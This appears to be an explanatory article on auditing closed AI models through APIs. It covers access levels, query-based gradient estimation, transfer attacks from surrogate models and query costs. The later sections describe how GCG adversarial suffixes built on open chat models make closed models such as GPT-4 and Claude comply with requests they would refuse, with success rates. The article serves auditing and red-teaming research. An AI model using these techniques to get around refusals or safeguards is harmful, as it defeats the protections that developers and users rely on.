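# Auditing closed AI models through an API: transfer attacks, gradient-free search and the limits of the interface

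## What an auditor can reach through an API

An AI audit is a structured evaluation of an AI system against criteria set in advance, such as a safety standard, a law against discrimination, or a claim the developer makes about its own product. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare it with the checks on American cars, where one federal agency tests vehicles against safety rules and another audits the fuel economy that manufacturers report. The auditor can be a team inside the company, a firm it hires, or a third party such as a regulator, a non-profit or a journalist. Third parties sometimes work without telling the company, in which case they have only the access that any customer has.

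Customers use most of the strongest AI models through an application programming interface (API), which lets outsiders send inputs to a model on the developer's servers and receive outputs. The model consists mainly of weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to an input, and these stay on the servers. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without its developer, study it and retrain it. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) warn that a leak would reveal the developer's trade secrets and could expose the public to misuse of the model. Some laws explicitly protect this secrecy. Cen and Alur cite California's consumer privacy act, which lets a business leave trade secrets out of its risk assessments.

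*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) describes companies becoming more restrictive about their data and architectures as more competitors enter the market, though the developers of Llama 4, Qwen and DeepSeek publish some of these details. An auditor of a closed model can use a model with public weights as a stand-in, called a surrogate model.

### One request and its possible answers

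A request to a model is structured text containing the model's name, a list of messages and some optional settings. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* documents one of the company's main endpoints, which are server addresses that each accept one kind of request. This endpoint returns the model's answer, the reason the model stopped writing and the number of tokens, or chunks of text, that it read and wrote. Models usually pick their words partly at random, so an auditor who wants to know how often an answer occurs needs many answers to the same input. A single request to this endpoint can return up to 128.

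For some models, the sender can request log-probabilities along with the text. The server then returns, for each position in the answer, up to 20 of the most likely tokens and the logarithm of each one's probability. The sender can also add a bias between −100 and 100 to the model's raw score for any token. At the extremes, this bias forbids the token or forces the model to choose it.

Fine-tuning yields a different number, the training loss. The developer further trains an existing model on examples the customer supplies, and does so on its own servers, so the customer never sees the weights. As the job runs, the server saves checkpoints, which OpenAI describes as versions of the model that are ready to use. Tessl, which hosts a copy of the documentation for OpenAI's software library, lists the training loss among the numbers attached to each checkpoint. This loss measures how far the model's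 output is from the answers in the customer's examples, so a fine-tuning job gives the customer a score for text they chose.

An auditor may also get only a refusal, and the cause matters. The model may decline in words, which is a fact about its behaviour. A content filter may remove the answer, in which case the response is labelled as filtered and the auditor does not see the removed text. Or the server may reject the request itself. A participant in the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quoted one such error: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models."

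An auditor cannot get log-probabilities from OpenAI's strongest models. These models reason before they answer, in tokens that OpenAI bills for but does not show, and OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells customers to remove log-probabilities from any request unless they set the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol do not accept "none", though cheaper models in the family, such as GPT-6 Luna, still do. OpenAI is also phasing out self-serve fine-tuning. In May 2026 it closed the service to organisations that had not used it before, and existing customers have until January 6, 2027 to start new jobs, according to a company notice quoted in the forum thread *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*. GPT-6 Astra does not support fine-tuning at all.

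Every answer also costs money. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. If an answer takes 1,000 output tokens, including hidden reasoning, 10,000 queries cost $500 for the output alone, or $250 with the batch discount. The query budget is the number of requests that an auditor's money, time and permissions allow. Methods that substitute for access to the weights differ enormously in how many queries they need.

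### Logits, losses and gradients

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard function called softmax turns the logits z into probabilities p:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The log-probability of token i is log pᵢ = zᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), where zᵢ is the token's logit. The second term is the same for every token, so the difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the two logits. An API that returns log-probabilities for the top tokens therefore gives an auditor their logits up to one unknown additive constant.

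OpenAI's reference page gives a harmless example, again with the message "Hello!". The model gave "Hello", the first token of its reply, a log-probability of −0.317 (about 73%) and the runner-up, "Hi", −1.319 (about 27%). All the other tokens in the vocabulary together had less than half a percent.

Suppose an auditor wants to find a greeting that makes the model open with "Hi" instead. The auditor needs a loss, which measures how far the output is from the chosen target. This is usually the negative log-probability of the target token. Here it is 1.319. A rewording that raised the probability of "Hi" to 50% would lower the loss to 0.69, and a loss of zero would mean the model always opened with "Hi". The auditor can try one rewording after another and keep whichever lowers the loss. This is gradient-free optimisation, and it needs only the scores.

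Someone who holds the weights can do better, because the weights give the gradient: the direction and rate at which the loss changes as the input changes. If x stands for the list of numbers by which the model represents the input, the chain rule of calculus splits the gradient into two factors:

∂L/∂x = Σⱼ (∂L/∂zⱼ) · (∂zⱼ/∂x)

The left factor in each product equals p − 1 for the target token and p for every other token. In the example, these are −0.73 for "Hi" and +0.73 for "Hello", so the loss falls if the logit of "Hi" rises or that of "Hello" drops. An auditor can calculate this factor from the log-probabilities alone. The right factor describes how each logit responds to a change in the input. Computing it exactly requires the model's weights, because the calculation runs back through every layer. Much of the work on closed models consists of finding a substitute for this factor, either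 by changing the input slightly and measuring the effect or by computing the factor on an open model.

Text is harder to attack than images in one respect, because it can't be changed by tiny amounts. An attacker can make a pixel slightly darker, but no token lies a hundredth of the way from "Hello" to "Hi". Casper and colleagues explain that even researchers with full access to a language model have to work around this, for example by using the gradient to choose which token swaps to test.

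The same search becomes an attack when its target is changed from "Hi" to an output that the developer has promised will not occur. An adversarial input is one designed to make a system fail. Auditors build such inputs to get evidence about a system's worst-case behavior, because ordinary test questions show how it usually behaves.

### Levels of access

Casper and colleagues sort audits by what the auditor can access. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. With grey-box access, the auditor also gets some internal information, such as token probabilities or the activations of some neurons (the intermediate results the model computes while producing an answer). With white-box access, the auditor can see the weights, activations and gradients, and can fine-tune the model. "Outside-the-box" access is a separate category that covers documents, source code, training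 data and the results of internal tests. The table condenses their list of techniques.

| Technique | What it draws on | Least access that allows it |
|---|---|---|
| Test sets; attacks written by hand | Queries | Black-box |
| Transfer attacks; gradient-free attacks | Queries | Black-box |
| Attacks guided by token probabilities | Probabilities | Grey-box |
| Gradient-based attacks, alone or combined with other methods | Gradients | De facto white-box |
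| Attacks on internal representations; study of the model's mechanisms | Weights and activations | De facto white-box |
| Fine-tuning | Further training | De facto white-box |
| Copying the weights | Unrestricted access | White-box |
| Review of methods, data and code | Company records | Outside-the-box |

An auditor with black-box access can use techniques such as transfer attacks and gradient-free attacks, neither of which needs the developer's help. In a transfer attack, the auditor builds an adversarial input using gradients from a surrogate model whose weights are available, then tries it on the closed model. In a gradient-free attack, the auditor searches for an adversarial input by querying the closed model directly and using its outputs to guide the search.

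A commercial API can offer more than one level of access. Access becomes grey-box when the server returns log-probabilities. A fine-tuning endpoint gives deeper access, and Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's endpoint for GPT-3.5, an earlier model, as an example of running an algorithm on a model's parameters from outside.

Other papers have adopted these terms, but not always in the same way. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, keep the black-, grey- and white-box categories but treat information about the model and time to test it as separate questions, so an evaluator can have plenty of one and little of another. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" to mean having the logs, system prompts and tool records of a deployed system but no access to the model's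 internals. A company that builds a product on someone else's model has grey-box access in that sense, but may have only black-box access by the definition of Casper and colleagues.

In the strict sense used by Casper and colleagues, "de facto white-box" access means that an auditor can run any analysis on the model indirectly but cannot copy its parameters. The computation runs on the developer's machines, as in the interfaces that some groups have built to run an auditor's code, and the gradients are exact because they come from the real weights. The developer has to agree to this and check what it sends back, since some results, such as the products of weights and activations, could allow an outsider to reconstruct the weights.

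In a looser sense, an auditor has de facto white-box access when they approximate white-box results through ordinary endpoints, using many queries or a surrogate model. This requires no special arrangement, but the results contain errors that the auditor must estimate, and they cover only the part of the model's internals that can be inferred from its outputs. Casper and colleagues would class this auditor's access as black-box or grey-box. Most experiments that researchers have run on closed commercial models use this kind of access, from estimating gradients to recovering a model's last layer.

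### The dispute over black-box audits

Casper and colleagues regard many black-box and grey-box attacks as "simply indirect or inefficient versions of white-box ones". Their example of an indirect method is the transfer attack. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, then among the leading models, came from gradients computed on open models. Their example of an inefficient method is gradient estimation, which uses many queries to approximate what an auditor with the weights could compute directly. They grant that some black-box methods compete well on language models, including evolutionary search and prompts written by people. But they still want white-box methods used alongside these, because the two find different failures. Black-box searches tend to produce readable sentences, while gradient-based ones find strings that look like gibberish to a person and that nobody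 would think to try.

The inefficiency objection concerns cost and precision, and leaves open how much an auditor with no other option can learn by accepting the expense. The other objections are more serious. An auditor can't test every possible input, so the choice of questions biases the result. The API exposes the model and its filters together, which makes it hard to tell which of them prevented a failure. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

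One of their examples concerns sycophancy, the tendency of a model to pander to the user's views. With black-box access, an auditor can argue that a model does not pander to conservatives or liberals only by collecting answers and finding no pandering in them. With access to the activations, the auditor could train a classifier to read the user's politics from the model's internal state. If the classifier failed, that would be stronger evidence, because a model that does not register the user's politics cannot adapt to them. (The inference is only as good as the classifier, and Casper and colleagues concede that such tools are imperfect.)

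Cen and Alur compare examining the trained model with examining its training data, training procedure or bare architecture. None of these alternatives determines how the finished system behaves, since the same data or the same architecture can produce models that differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness. Only the trained model provides direct evidence about the system that people will use. Black-box access is the weakest form of access to the trained model, and Cen and Alur argue that auditors should have at least that much.

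Cen and Alur also see several advantages in this kind of access. It exposes the fewest secrets. It lets the auditor test situations that have not yet arisen, as a crash test does for a car. The same audit still works after the developer changes the architecture, so regulators can standardise it. Software is also easier to test than people. To test a hiring department for bias, an auditor would have to assemble the staff and give them invented applications, and the staff could hide their real preferences. An AI system can process such applications all day. Cen and Alur call the results "guaranteed to be faithful" to behaviour in practice. That is too strong, given the earlier point about developers who know the questions, and Cen and Alur list protection against manipulation among the open problems.

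The two papers contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest. Cen and Alur describe black-box access as a minimum and write that it is not sufficient in every context. For example, it cannot reveal what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. Casper and colleagues deny that this minimum is enough for a rigorous audit. The remaining disagreement depends largely on the kind of claim being audited, which can be seen in the notation that Cen and Alur borrow from statistics. They write a requirement as a function g, so that a system f complies when g(f) ≤ 0.

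An auditor can check a requirement about rates by sampling. New York City's Local Law 144, for example, demands bias audits of automated hiring tools, and a simple version of such a test sets g(f) to the difference between the selection rates of two groups, minus the tolerated difference. Cen and Alur see no clear need for anything beyond black-box access in this case. The same holds for the example in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026), a claim that an image classifier keeps a certain accuracy under a specified kind of noise, because the auditor can add the noise to the pictures and count the errors.

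A safety requirement often concerns the worst case instead. Then g(f) is the largest loss (the harm in an output) over a whole set of inputs, minus a tolerated maximum. A single input whose loss exceeds that maximum proves that the system does not comply, but no finite number of passing inputs can prove compliance unless the auditor makes assumptions about the untested ones. Cen and Alur note that a statistical test, similarly, can reject the starting presumption but never confirm it. If the auditor presumes compliance, a system with a rare failure will pass every audit that misses the failure.

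Cen and Alur discuss presuming non-compliance as one remedy, so that the developer carries the burden of proof and has a reason to offer more access. Auditors cannot impose that rule by themselves, but they can improve the search. The value of a black-box audit for a claim about the worst case depends on how good that search is.

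## Estimating gradients from queries: the Google Cloud Vision experiment

In December 2017 four researchers got Google Cloud Vision, an image-recognition API, to label a photograph of two skiers as a dog. The API returns labels for an image with a confidence score for each. The researchers had no access to the model's weights, so they sent altered pictures to the API and used the scores to decide what to alter next. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) describe this in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* as the first targeted attack on the service. A targeted attack must produce a wrong label chosen in advance, which is harder than an untargeted attack, where any wrong label will do.

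Without the weights, Ilyas and colleagues could not calculate the gradient of the score, so they estimated it from queries. They also ran their method on a public classifier and counted the queries, which shows auditors how many the method needs for each kind of feedback an API might return.

### From random noise to a gradient

To a classifier, a colour image is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, three for each pixel. Let F(x) be the score of the target label for the image x, and let δ be a list of changes, one for each number. The auditor sends two images, x + σδ and x − σδ, where σ is a small step size. The difference between their scores gives the slope of F in that direction:

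[F(x + σδ) − F(x − σδ)] / 2σ ≈ ∇F · δ

This is a finite difference. The right-hand side is the dot product of the gradient and δ, so one pair of queries shows how much of the gradient lies along δ. The simplest version changes one number at a time. Natural evolution strategies (NES) change all the numbers at once and at random. Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues set out this family of methods in *Natural Evolution Strategies* (2011).

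The derivation starts from the average score over a cloud of noisy copies of the image, F_σ(x) = E[F(x + σδ)], where each entry of δ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Write θ for a noisy copy and π(θ | x) for its probability density. Only this density depends on x, so the gradient of the average is

∇F_σ(x) = ∫ F(θ) ∇π(θ | x) dθ = E[F(θ) ∇ log π(θ | x)]

The second step uses the identity ∇π = π ∇ log π. For normal noise, ∇ log π(θ | x) equals (θ − x)/σ², which is δ/σ. That leaves

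∇F_σ(x) = E[F(x + σδ) δ] / σ

The formula contains values of F but no derivatives of it, so an auditor can approximate it with queries alone. Since −δ is as likely as δ, the auditor can also send the queries in opposite pairs. With m random directions and 2m queries, the estimate is

g = (1/m) Σᵢ { [F(x + σδᵢ) − F(x − σδᵢ)] / 2σ } δᵢ

For each random direction, the method scores the image once with the noise added and once with the same noise subtracted, then weights the direction by the difference between the two scores. Pairing leaves the average unchanged but makes the estimate much steadier. If the score is about 0.5 everywhere near the image and σ is 0.001, each direction would get a weight of about 500 without pairing, whether or not it affected the score. With pairing, the subtraction cancels the 0.5 that both scores share.

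Wierstra and colleagues also let the method adjust the width and shape of the cloud, and they added a correction, the natural gradient, to keep those adjustments stable. Ilyas and colleagues kept both fixed, so their method is closer to finite differences along random directions. They make this connection in an earlier version of the paper, *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (2017).

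For example, suppose the input consists of two numbers and the score is linear, with gradient (3, −2) and a value of 0.50 at the starting point. Let σ = 0.01 and the directions be (1, 0.5) and (−0.5, 1).

- The first pair of queries returns 0.52 and 0.48. The slope is 0.04/0.02 = 2, and the weighted direction is (2, 1).
- The second pair returns 0.465 and 0.535. The slope is −3.5, and the weighted direction is (1.75, −3.5).

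The average of the two is (1.875, −1.25), or 0.625 times (3, −2), so it points exactly along the gradient. Its length doesn't matter much because the attacker chooses the step size.

In this example, the average points in the same direction as the gradient because the two directions are perpendicular and equally long. If the second direction had been (1, 0), its slope would have been 3 and the average would have been (2.5, 0.5), which is 45 degrees away from the gradient.

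### Why a poor estimate is good enough

In a space with thousands of dimensions, random directions are nearly perpendicular and nearly equal in length, so that problem almost disappears, but the estimate then uses far too few directions. The main experiment used Inception v3, an image classifier whose input is 299 by 299 pixels in three colours, or 268,203 numbers. Ilyas and colleagues drew at most 50 directions for each estimate, and the estimate captures only the part of the gradient that lies in those directions. With m directions in d dimensions, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is about √(m/d). Here that is 0.014, so the angle is less than one degree short of a right angle.

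The estimate is also much too long. With a single random direction, nearly all of its length is noise. Nesterov (2011) proved in *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions* that the estimate's expected squared length can then be up to d + 4 times that of the true gradient.

An attack can still succeed because it takes many small steps. The errors in successive estimates point in unrelated directions and partly cancel, while the small correct parts add up because the true gradient changes slowly. *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) found that the gradients at successive steps of such an attack typically had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, where 1 would mean the same direction.

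They also tested how accurate a gradient has to be for an attack to work. For 1,000 images, they took the signs of the true gradient, kept a random 20% of them and replaced the rest with random signs. A single step in the resulting direction made the classifier mislabel more than 60% of the images. About half of the random signs were correct by chance, so roughly 60% of the 268,203 signs for each image were correct, compared with 50% for pure noise.

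A smaller step size σ follows the slope more closely, but rounding or noise in the scores may then hide the difference between them. Ilyas and colleagues used 0.001 on a classifier they ran themselves. An ordinary image file stores each pixel value at one of 256 levels, about 0.004 apart, so saving the picture would remove most added noise of that size. An auditor who uploads files to an API therefore needs to add larger noise.

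### One number at a time, and what theory predicts

The earlier way to estimate a gradient was to change each number in the image separately. In *ZOO*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) calculated that for Inception v3 this would take 536,406 queries per gradient, two for each of the 268,203 numbers, and a targeted attack can need hundreds of gradients. At 10 milliseconds per query, one gradient would take about an hour and a half. They therefore estimated the gradient for only a few numbers at a time, updated those, and moved on to others, starting with the pixels that seemed to matter most. Even so, Ilyas and colleagues estimated that a targeted attack with such methods would take around a million queries or more.

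Using random directions does not remove the dependence on dimension. Most of the theory concerns convex functions, which are bowl-shaped, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. In *Random Gradient-Free Minimization of Convex Functions*, Nesterov and Spokoiny (2017) proved that, for these functions, a method using random directions and function values usually needs at most d times as many iterations as one that uses gradients, where d is the number of dimensions.

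Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, studied the case where each measurement contains random noise. To get within ε of the minimum, a method with gradients needs on the order of 1/ε² steps. A method that can query two points under the same noise needs on the order of d/ε², where d is the number of dimensions, and they proved that no method can improve on this except by constant or logarithmic factors. If the method can query only one point before the noise changes, the number of steps grows at least as fast as d²/ε². Two requests to an API whose answers vary at random usually do not share their randomness, so an auditor cannot count on the d/ε² rate.

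It took longer to settle whether the factor d is unavoidable when the values are exact. Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues (2026), in *How to Look Inside the Black Box*, point out that the lower bound from Duchi and colleagues does not carry over to that case. They cite a newer proof for exact values, which shows that for smooth convex functions and a certain range of accuracies, the factor d applies to every method that uses only function values. The factor falls to √d if the minimum lies in a region that favours changes to a few numbers over changes to all of them.

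### What each kind of feedback costs

Ilyas and colleagues tested their method under three restrictions they had seen in real services. They took 1,000 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and gave each a random target label. No pixel value could change by more than 0.05. An attack succeeded only if the classifier gave the altered image its target label.

In the first setting, the attacker sees the probability of every label but has a limited number of queries. The attacker estimates the gradient, moves every pixel value a small fixed amount in the estimated direction, trims any change larger than 0.05, and repeats. With a budget of L queries and N queries per estimate, the attacker can take L/N steps.

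In the second setting, the API returns scores only for the top few labels. The experiment used the hardest version, in which the attacker sees one label and its score. An attacker who starts from the picture of the skiers cannot measure the score for "dog", because "dog" is not on the list. The attack therefore starts from a picture of a dog and moves it as close to the picture of the skiers as it can while "dog" stays on the list. It then uses estimated gradients to raise the score for "dog", and repeats both steps until the image is within the permitted distance of the picture of the skiers.

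The third setting provides labels without scores. The attacker has to estimate a score by adding random noise to the image many times and counting how often the classifier still returns the target label. This works because noise changes the label more often when an image is near the edge of the "dog" region than when it is well inside. Ilyas and colleagues used 50 noisy copies for each estimate, which accounts for most of the extra queries, since 50 times the median for the second setting is about 2.5 million. They tested this setting on only 100 images.

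As an example of what queries cost, they quote the price of an image filter from Clarifai, a company that sold image recognition through an API. The first 2,500 queries were free, and further queries cost at least $2.40 per 1,000. The last column of the table applies that price to the median query counts without deducting the free queries.

| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries | Cost per image |
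|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of all labels | 99.2% | 11,550 | $28 |
| Top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 | $119 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million | $6,480 |

At the same price, a single gradient measured one number at a time would cost $1,287.

A provider that withholds scores makes the same evidence more than 200 times as expensive to obtain. The medians also make the method look somewhat more efficient than it is. The 2017 version reports the same 99.2% success rate with full probabilities but gives the mean, 24,780 queries, which suggests that a minority of images needed far more queries than the rest. An auditor who wants a failure rate over 1,000 images has to pay for the mean number of queries per image, or about $59,000 in total.

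Finding failures that survive a change of viewpoint takes many more queries. The 2017 version includes a test on ten images, which were altered to keep a wrong target label when rotated by up to 30 degrees either way. They kept it in 95.7% of random rotations, and each took a mean of 3.78 million queries.

In *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019), Juuti, Atli and Asokan reran the attack for the second setting on four classifiers. With up to 100,000 queries per image, it succeeded on 88% to 94% of images, depending on the classifier, and used about 29,000 to 44,000 queries on average. With 1,000 queries, it succeeded on none. An auditor limited to 1,000 queries per image would therefore have found no failures with this attack, even though most images had one.

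These query counts are high, but well below what the theory seems to require. The median attack with full probabilities used 11,550 queries, fewer than a twentieth of the dimension. Part of the reason is that the theorems concern finding the minimum of the worst function in a class, while an attacker can stop as soon as the label changes, and image classifiers are not the worst case. The 2017 version also attacked a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of images with 3,072 numbers each. These inputs are 87 times smaller than those of Inception v3, but the mean number of queries was only five times lower, at 4,910. The two networks differ in other ways, so this is weak evidence about the effect of dimension alone.

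Gasnikov and colleagues discuss a similar puzzle with MeZO, which fine-tunes language models using the same kind of two-point estimate. It works even though the models have around a billion weights. One hypothesis is that the number of loss evaluations it needs depends on an "effective dimension", the number of directions in which the loss really varies, and that this is much smaller than the number of weights.

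### The skiers and the dog

Google Cloud Vision was harder to attack than the classifier in the experiment's top-score setting, because nobody outside Google had a full list of its labels, the number of labels it returned varied from image to image, and its confidence scores did not behave like probabilities. Ilyas and colleagues started from a photograph of a dog and allowed each pixel value to differ from the picture of the skiers by up to 0.1, twice the limit in the main experiment. The final image looked like the skiers, but Cloud Vision labelled it "Dog" with a score of 91%, followed by "Dog Like Mammal" at 87% and "Snow" at 84%.

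The paper does not report how many queries the attack took. Juuti and colleagues put the total at about 170 gradient estimates and 20,000 queries, which would have cost about $26 at Google's 2019 prices. They also altered the same photo of skiers so that it was classified as a dog, but used only about 500 queries, or $0.60, by taking gradients from open surrogate models instead of estimating them.

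By March 2019 the original image no longer fooled the service, because Google had retrained the model. The service kept changing while Juuti and colleagues tested it. In January they could fool it with about 400 queries and image changes of at most 0.05, but by May they needed about 500 queries and changes of up to 0.1. An outside auditor usually cannot keep a copy of the version tested, so such a finding may be impossible to reproduce a year later.

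The targeted result was also a single picture, so it proves that the service could fail in this way but not how often. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) reported a success rate for an easier task, removing the top three labels that Cloud Vision assigned to an image. The attack succeeded on 70% of 50 random images within 5,000 calls per image, which cost $7.50 at the price quoted in the paper. With a sample of 50, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way.

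### Cheaper searches and defences

Guo and colleagues search for a successful change to the image without estimating a gradient. Their method picks a random direction from a fixed set of perpendicular ones and adds a small step along it to the image. If the probability of the correct label falls, the method keeps the step. Otherwise it tries the opposite step, and if that fails too, it moves on to another direction. Each update takes about 1.5 queries. In targeted attacks on another ImageNet classifier, the method succeeded on every image with an average of 7,899 queries, while the method of Ilyas and colleagues succeeded on 98.7% with an average of 20,614. Guo and colleagues attribute their result to most images lying so close to a boundary between labels that the exact route to it hardly matters.

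*Prior Convictions* instead improves the gradient estimate. It proves that the NES estimate is close to the best possible without prior knowledge of the gradient. But attackers do know that successive gradients are similar, as are the gradients at neighbouring pixels. In untargeted attacks limited to 10,000 queries, using both facts cut the failure rate from 22.2% to 4.6% and the average number of queries from 1,735 to 1,117.

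Other attacks use only the model's final decision. The best known, the Boundary Attack, starts from an image that already has a wrong label and moves along the edge of that label's region towards the original picture. Guo and colleagues list average query counts for three such methods in untargeted attacks, ranging from 30,000 to 123,407. Their own method, which uses the model's output probabilities, averaged 1,665.

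All these methods send thousands of nearly identical images, which ordinary customers rarely do. Some defences therefore compare each request with recent ones from the same account and flag the account when too many are alike, even if no single image looks suspicious. The provider can then slow the account down or block it. Such a defence cannot distinguish an attacker from an auditor working without the developer's permission, so it can end an audit long before the query budget runs out.

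### Why the method stops at text

The estimator needs a score for the input x with a small amount of noise added to it. Formally, Gasnikov and colleagues require the function to have a value everywhere in a neighbourhood of the points of interest. Images meet this requirement well enough because a pixel can take 256 closely spaced levels, but text does not because it cannot change by tiny amounts.

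Someone with a language model's weights can avoid this difficulty by adding noise to the numbers that represent each token. MeZO avoids it by adding noise to the weights instead. A customer of a text API can do neither, because the API accepts only text.

An auditor of a language model can compare the scores of two wordings, but the difference measures the effect of one particular substitution and gives little information about other words that could go in the same place. With an image, a slope measured along one direction also predicts the effect of slightly larger and smaller steps, and slopes along different directions can be combined into a gradient. The effects of word substitutions can't be extrapolated or combined in this way, so a search over text has to choose its candidates differently.

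## Attacks built on open models and tried on closed ones

An auditor who can't calculate a closed model's gradient can calculate an open model's instead and hope the two are similar, as Juuti and colleagues did with Google Cloud Vision. Auditors have an even stronger reason to try a transfer attack with text, because they can't estimate the closed model's gradient from queries.

The weak point of these attacks is the transfer from the open model to the closed one. Inputs that defeat the open model may work on the closed one most of the time or not at all, and an outsider has no direct way to know which in advance.

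### A surrogate trained on the target's answers

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, trained the surrogate themselves. Their first target was an image classifier hosted by MetaMind, a company whose API trained classifiers for its customers. They uploaded 50,000 images of handwritten digits, and 36 hours later MetaMind gave them access to a classifier that was 94.97% accurate. It returned a label for each image they sent, but no confidence score. They did not know its architecture or how MetaMind had trained it.

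To copy such a classifier directly, they would have needed tens of thousands of labelled images. They started with 150 and generated the rest. First they sent the images to MetaMind, recorded the labels and trained a small network on the pairs. Then they made a new image from each old one by shifting every pixel a small step λ in the direction that raised the small network's score for the label:

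x_new = x + λ · sign(∂F_label(x)/∂x)

Papernot and colleagues sent the new images to MetaMind for labels, retrained the surrogate and repeated the process. The set doubles with every round, so 100 starting images become 6,400 after six rounds. The formula concentrates the queries along directions in which the answers vary, which helps the surrogate find the boundaries between digits. When they tried images of random noise instead, the surrogate could not learn from them.

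The finished surrogate labelled only 81.20% of test digits correctly, but when Papernot and colleagues used its gradients to alter 10,000 test digits, MetaMind's classifier mislabelled 84.24% of them. With a surrogate that started from 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad, the figure was 78.72%. In a test on traffic signs, attacks built on less accurate surrogates worked at least as well as those built on more accurate ones. An auditor therefore can't use a surrogate's accuracy to judge how well its attacks will work on the target.

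"Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning" repeated the attack on digit classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, using logistic regression, a very simple kind of classifier, as the surrogate. After 800 queries, Amazon's model mislabelled 96.19% of the altered digits and Google's 88.94%. According to Amazon's documentation, its model was also a logistic regression, which probably helped the attack.

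Those 800 queries were enough for all 10,000 images, whereas the gradient estimates of Ilyas and colleagues took a median of 11,550 queries per image. But the digits were a much easier target. Each digit image has 784 input values instead of 268,203, any wrong label counted as a success, and pixel values could change by 0.3, six times the limit in the other experiment. Ilyas and colleagues also point out that the Google service in the earlier attack trained models on users' small datasets, while Google trained Cloud Vision on large amounts of its own data.

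In one experiment, the surrogate's gradients worked better than the target's own. Some defences make a model's output almost flat around ordinary inputs, so its gradient gives an attacker little guidance even though inputs that cause errors remain nearby. Papernot and colleagues trained a classifier of this kind on their own machines. Attacks using its real gradients succeeded 10.12% of the time, and attacks using a surrogate's gradients succeeded 38.54%. Casper and colleagues view many black-box attacks as just indirect versions of white-box ones. This result is an exception, although an auditor with the weights could also train a surrogate. When Papernot and colleagues trained the classifier to resist larger changes, the surrogate's success rate dropped to 1.31%.

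### Suffixes from open chat models

A surrogate for a chat model would have to be a large language model itself, which most auditors cannot train from scratch. But by 2023, other groups had published the weights of chat models such as Vicuna and Guanaco. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used these models to search for suffixes, short strings of tokens that make a model comply when added to a request it should refuse.

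Their loss is the negative log-probability of a target, as in the greeting example, but the target is now a sequence of tokens y₁, y₂, … that forms the opening of a compliant answer. For a request r and a suffix s:

L(s) = −log p(y | r, s) = −Σₖ log p(yₖ | r, s, y₁ … yₖ₋₁)

Zou and colleagues targeted only the opening of the model's response because many different answers would count as compliance, and because a model that has begun to comply usually continues.

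Their search method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses the open models' gradients to choose which tokens to replace. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, its embedding. If eᵢ is the embedding of the current token and eᵥ that of a possible replacement, the gradient predicts the loss after the swap:

L(eᵥ) ≈ L(eᵢ) + ∇L · (eᵥ − eᵢ)

*TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives GCG's ranking of candidates from this approximation. The approximation is accurate for small changes, but replacing a whole token is a large change, so GCG uses the prediction only to shortlist swaps. It then measures the true loss for a random sample of the shortlist and keeps the best swap. In the main experiments on single models, each search tested 512 candidates per step for 500 steps, a total of 256,000 candidate suffixes. Testing them through a commercial API would have required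 a paid request for each one.

A suffix fitted to one request on one model may exploit a quirk of that combination. To find something more general, Zou and colleagues added up the losses for 25 requests and several models and looked for a single suffix that lowered the total:

minimise over s: Σₘ Σᵢ L(s; model m, request i)

A suffix that succeeds in all these cases probably relies on something the models have in common, which other models may share. The method adds the models' gradients, each of which has one entry for every token in the model's vocabulary, so the models must divide text into the same tokens. Vicuna and Guanaco do, because both derive from Meta's LLaMA.

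Zou and colleagues then tried the suffixes on closed models with 388 new requests. Without a suffix, GPT-4 complied with 8.0% of the requests, GPT-3.5 with 1.8%, and Claude 1, Claude 2 and Google's PaLM 2 with none. With four suffixes to try on each request, at least one worked for 86.6% of the requests on GPT-3.5, 66.0% on PaLM 2, 47.9% on Claude 1 and 46.9% on GPT-4. On Claude 2 the figure was 2.1%. (The test was easier to pass on PaLM 2, where the researchers checked eight answers per attempt and counted one harmful answer as a success.)

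An attack's success could depend on the choice of surrogate. The better of two suffixes built on Vicuna alone worked on Claude 1 for 2.6% of requests, while a suffix built on Vicuna and Guanaco together worked for 37.6%. An auditor who had used only Vicuna would have concluded that Claude 1 was almost immune. On GPT-4, the suffix built on both models did slightly worse than the Vicuna one, at 29.1% against 34.5%.

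### Why some targets were easier than others

Zou and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 was an easy target because Vicuna's developers had trained it on conversations with ChatGPT. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and attacks on image recognition models transfer much better between a model and its distilled copy than between unrelated models. If this is the reason, the low success rate on Claude 2 is weak evidence that newer models are more robust, since nobody had tested Claude 2 with attacks built on a comparable copy of Claude.

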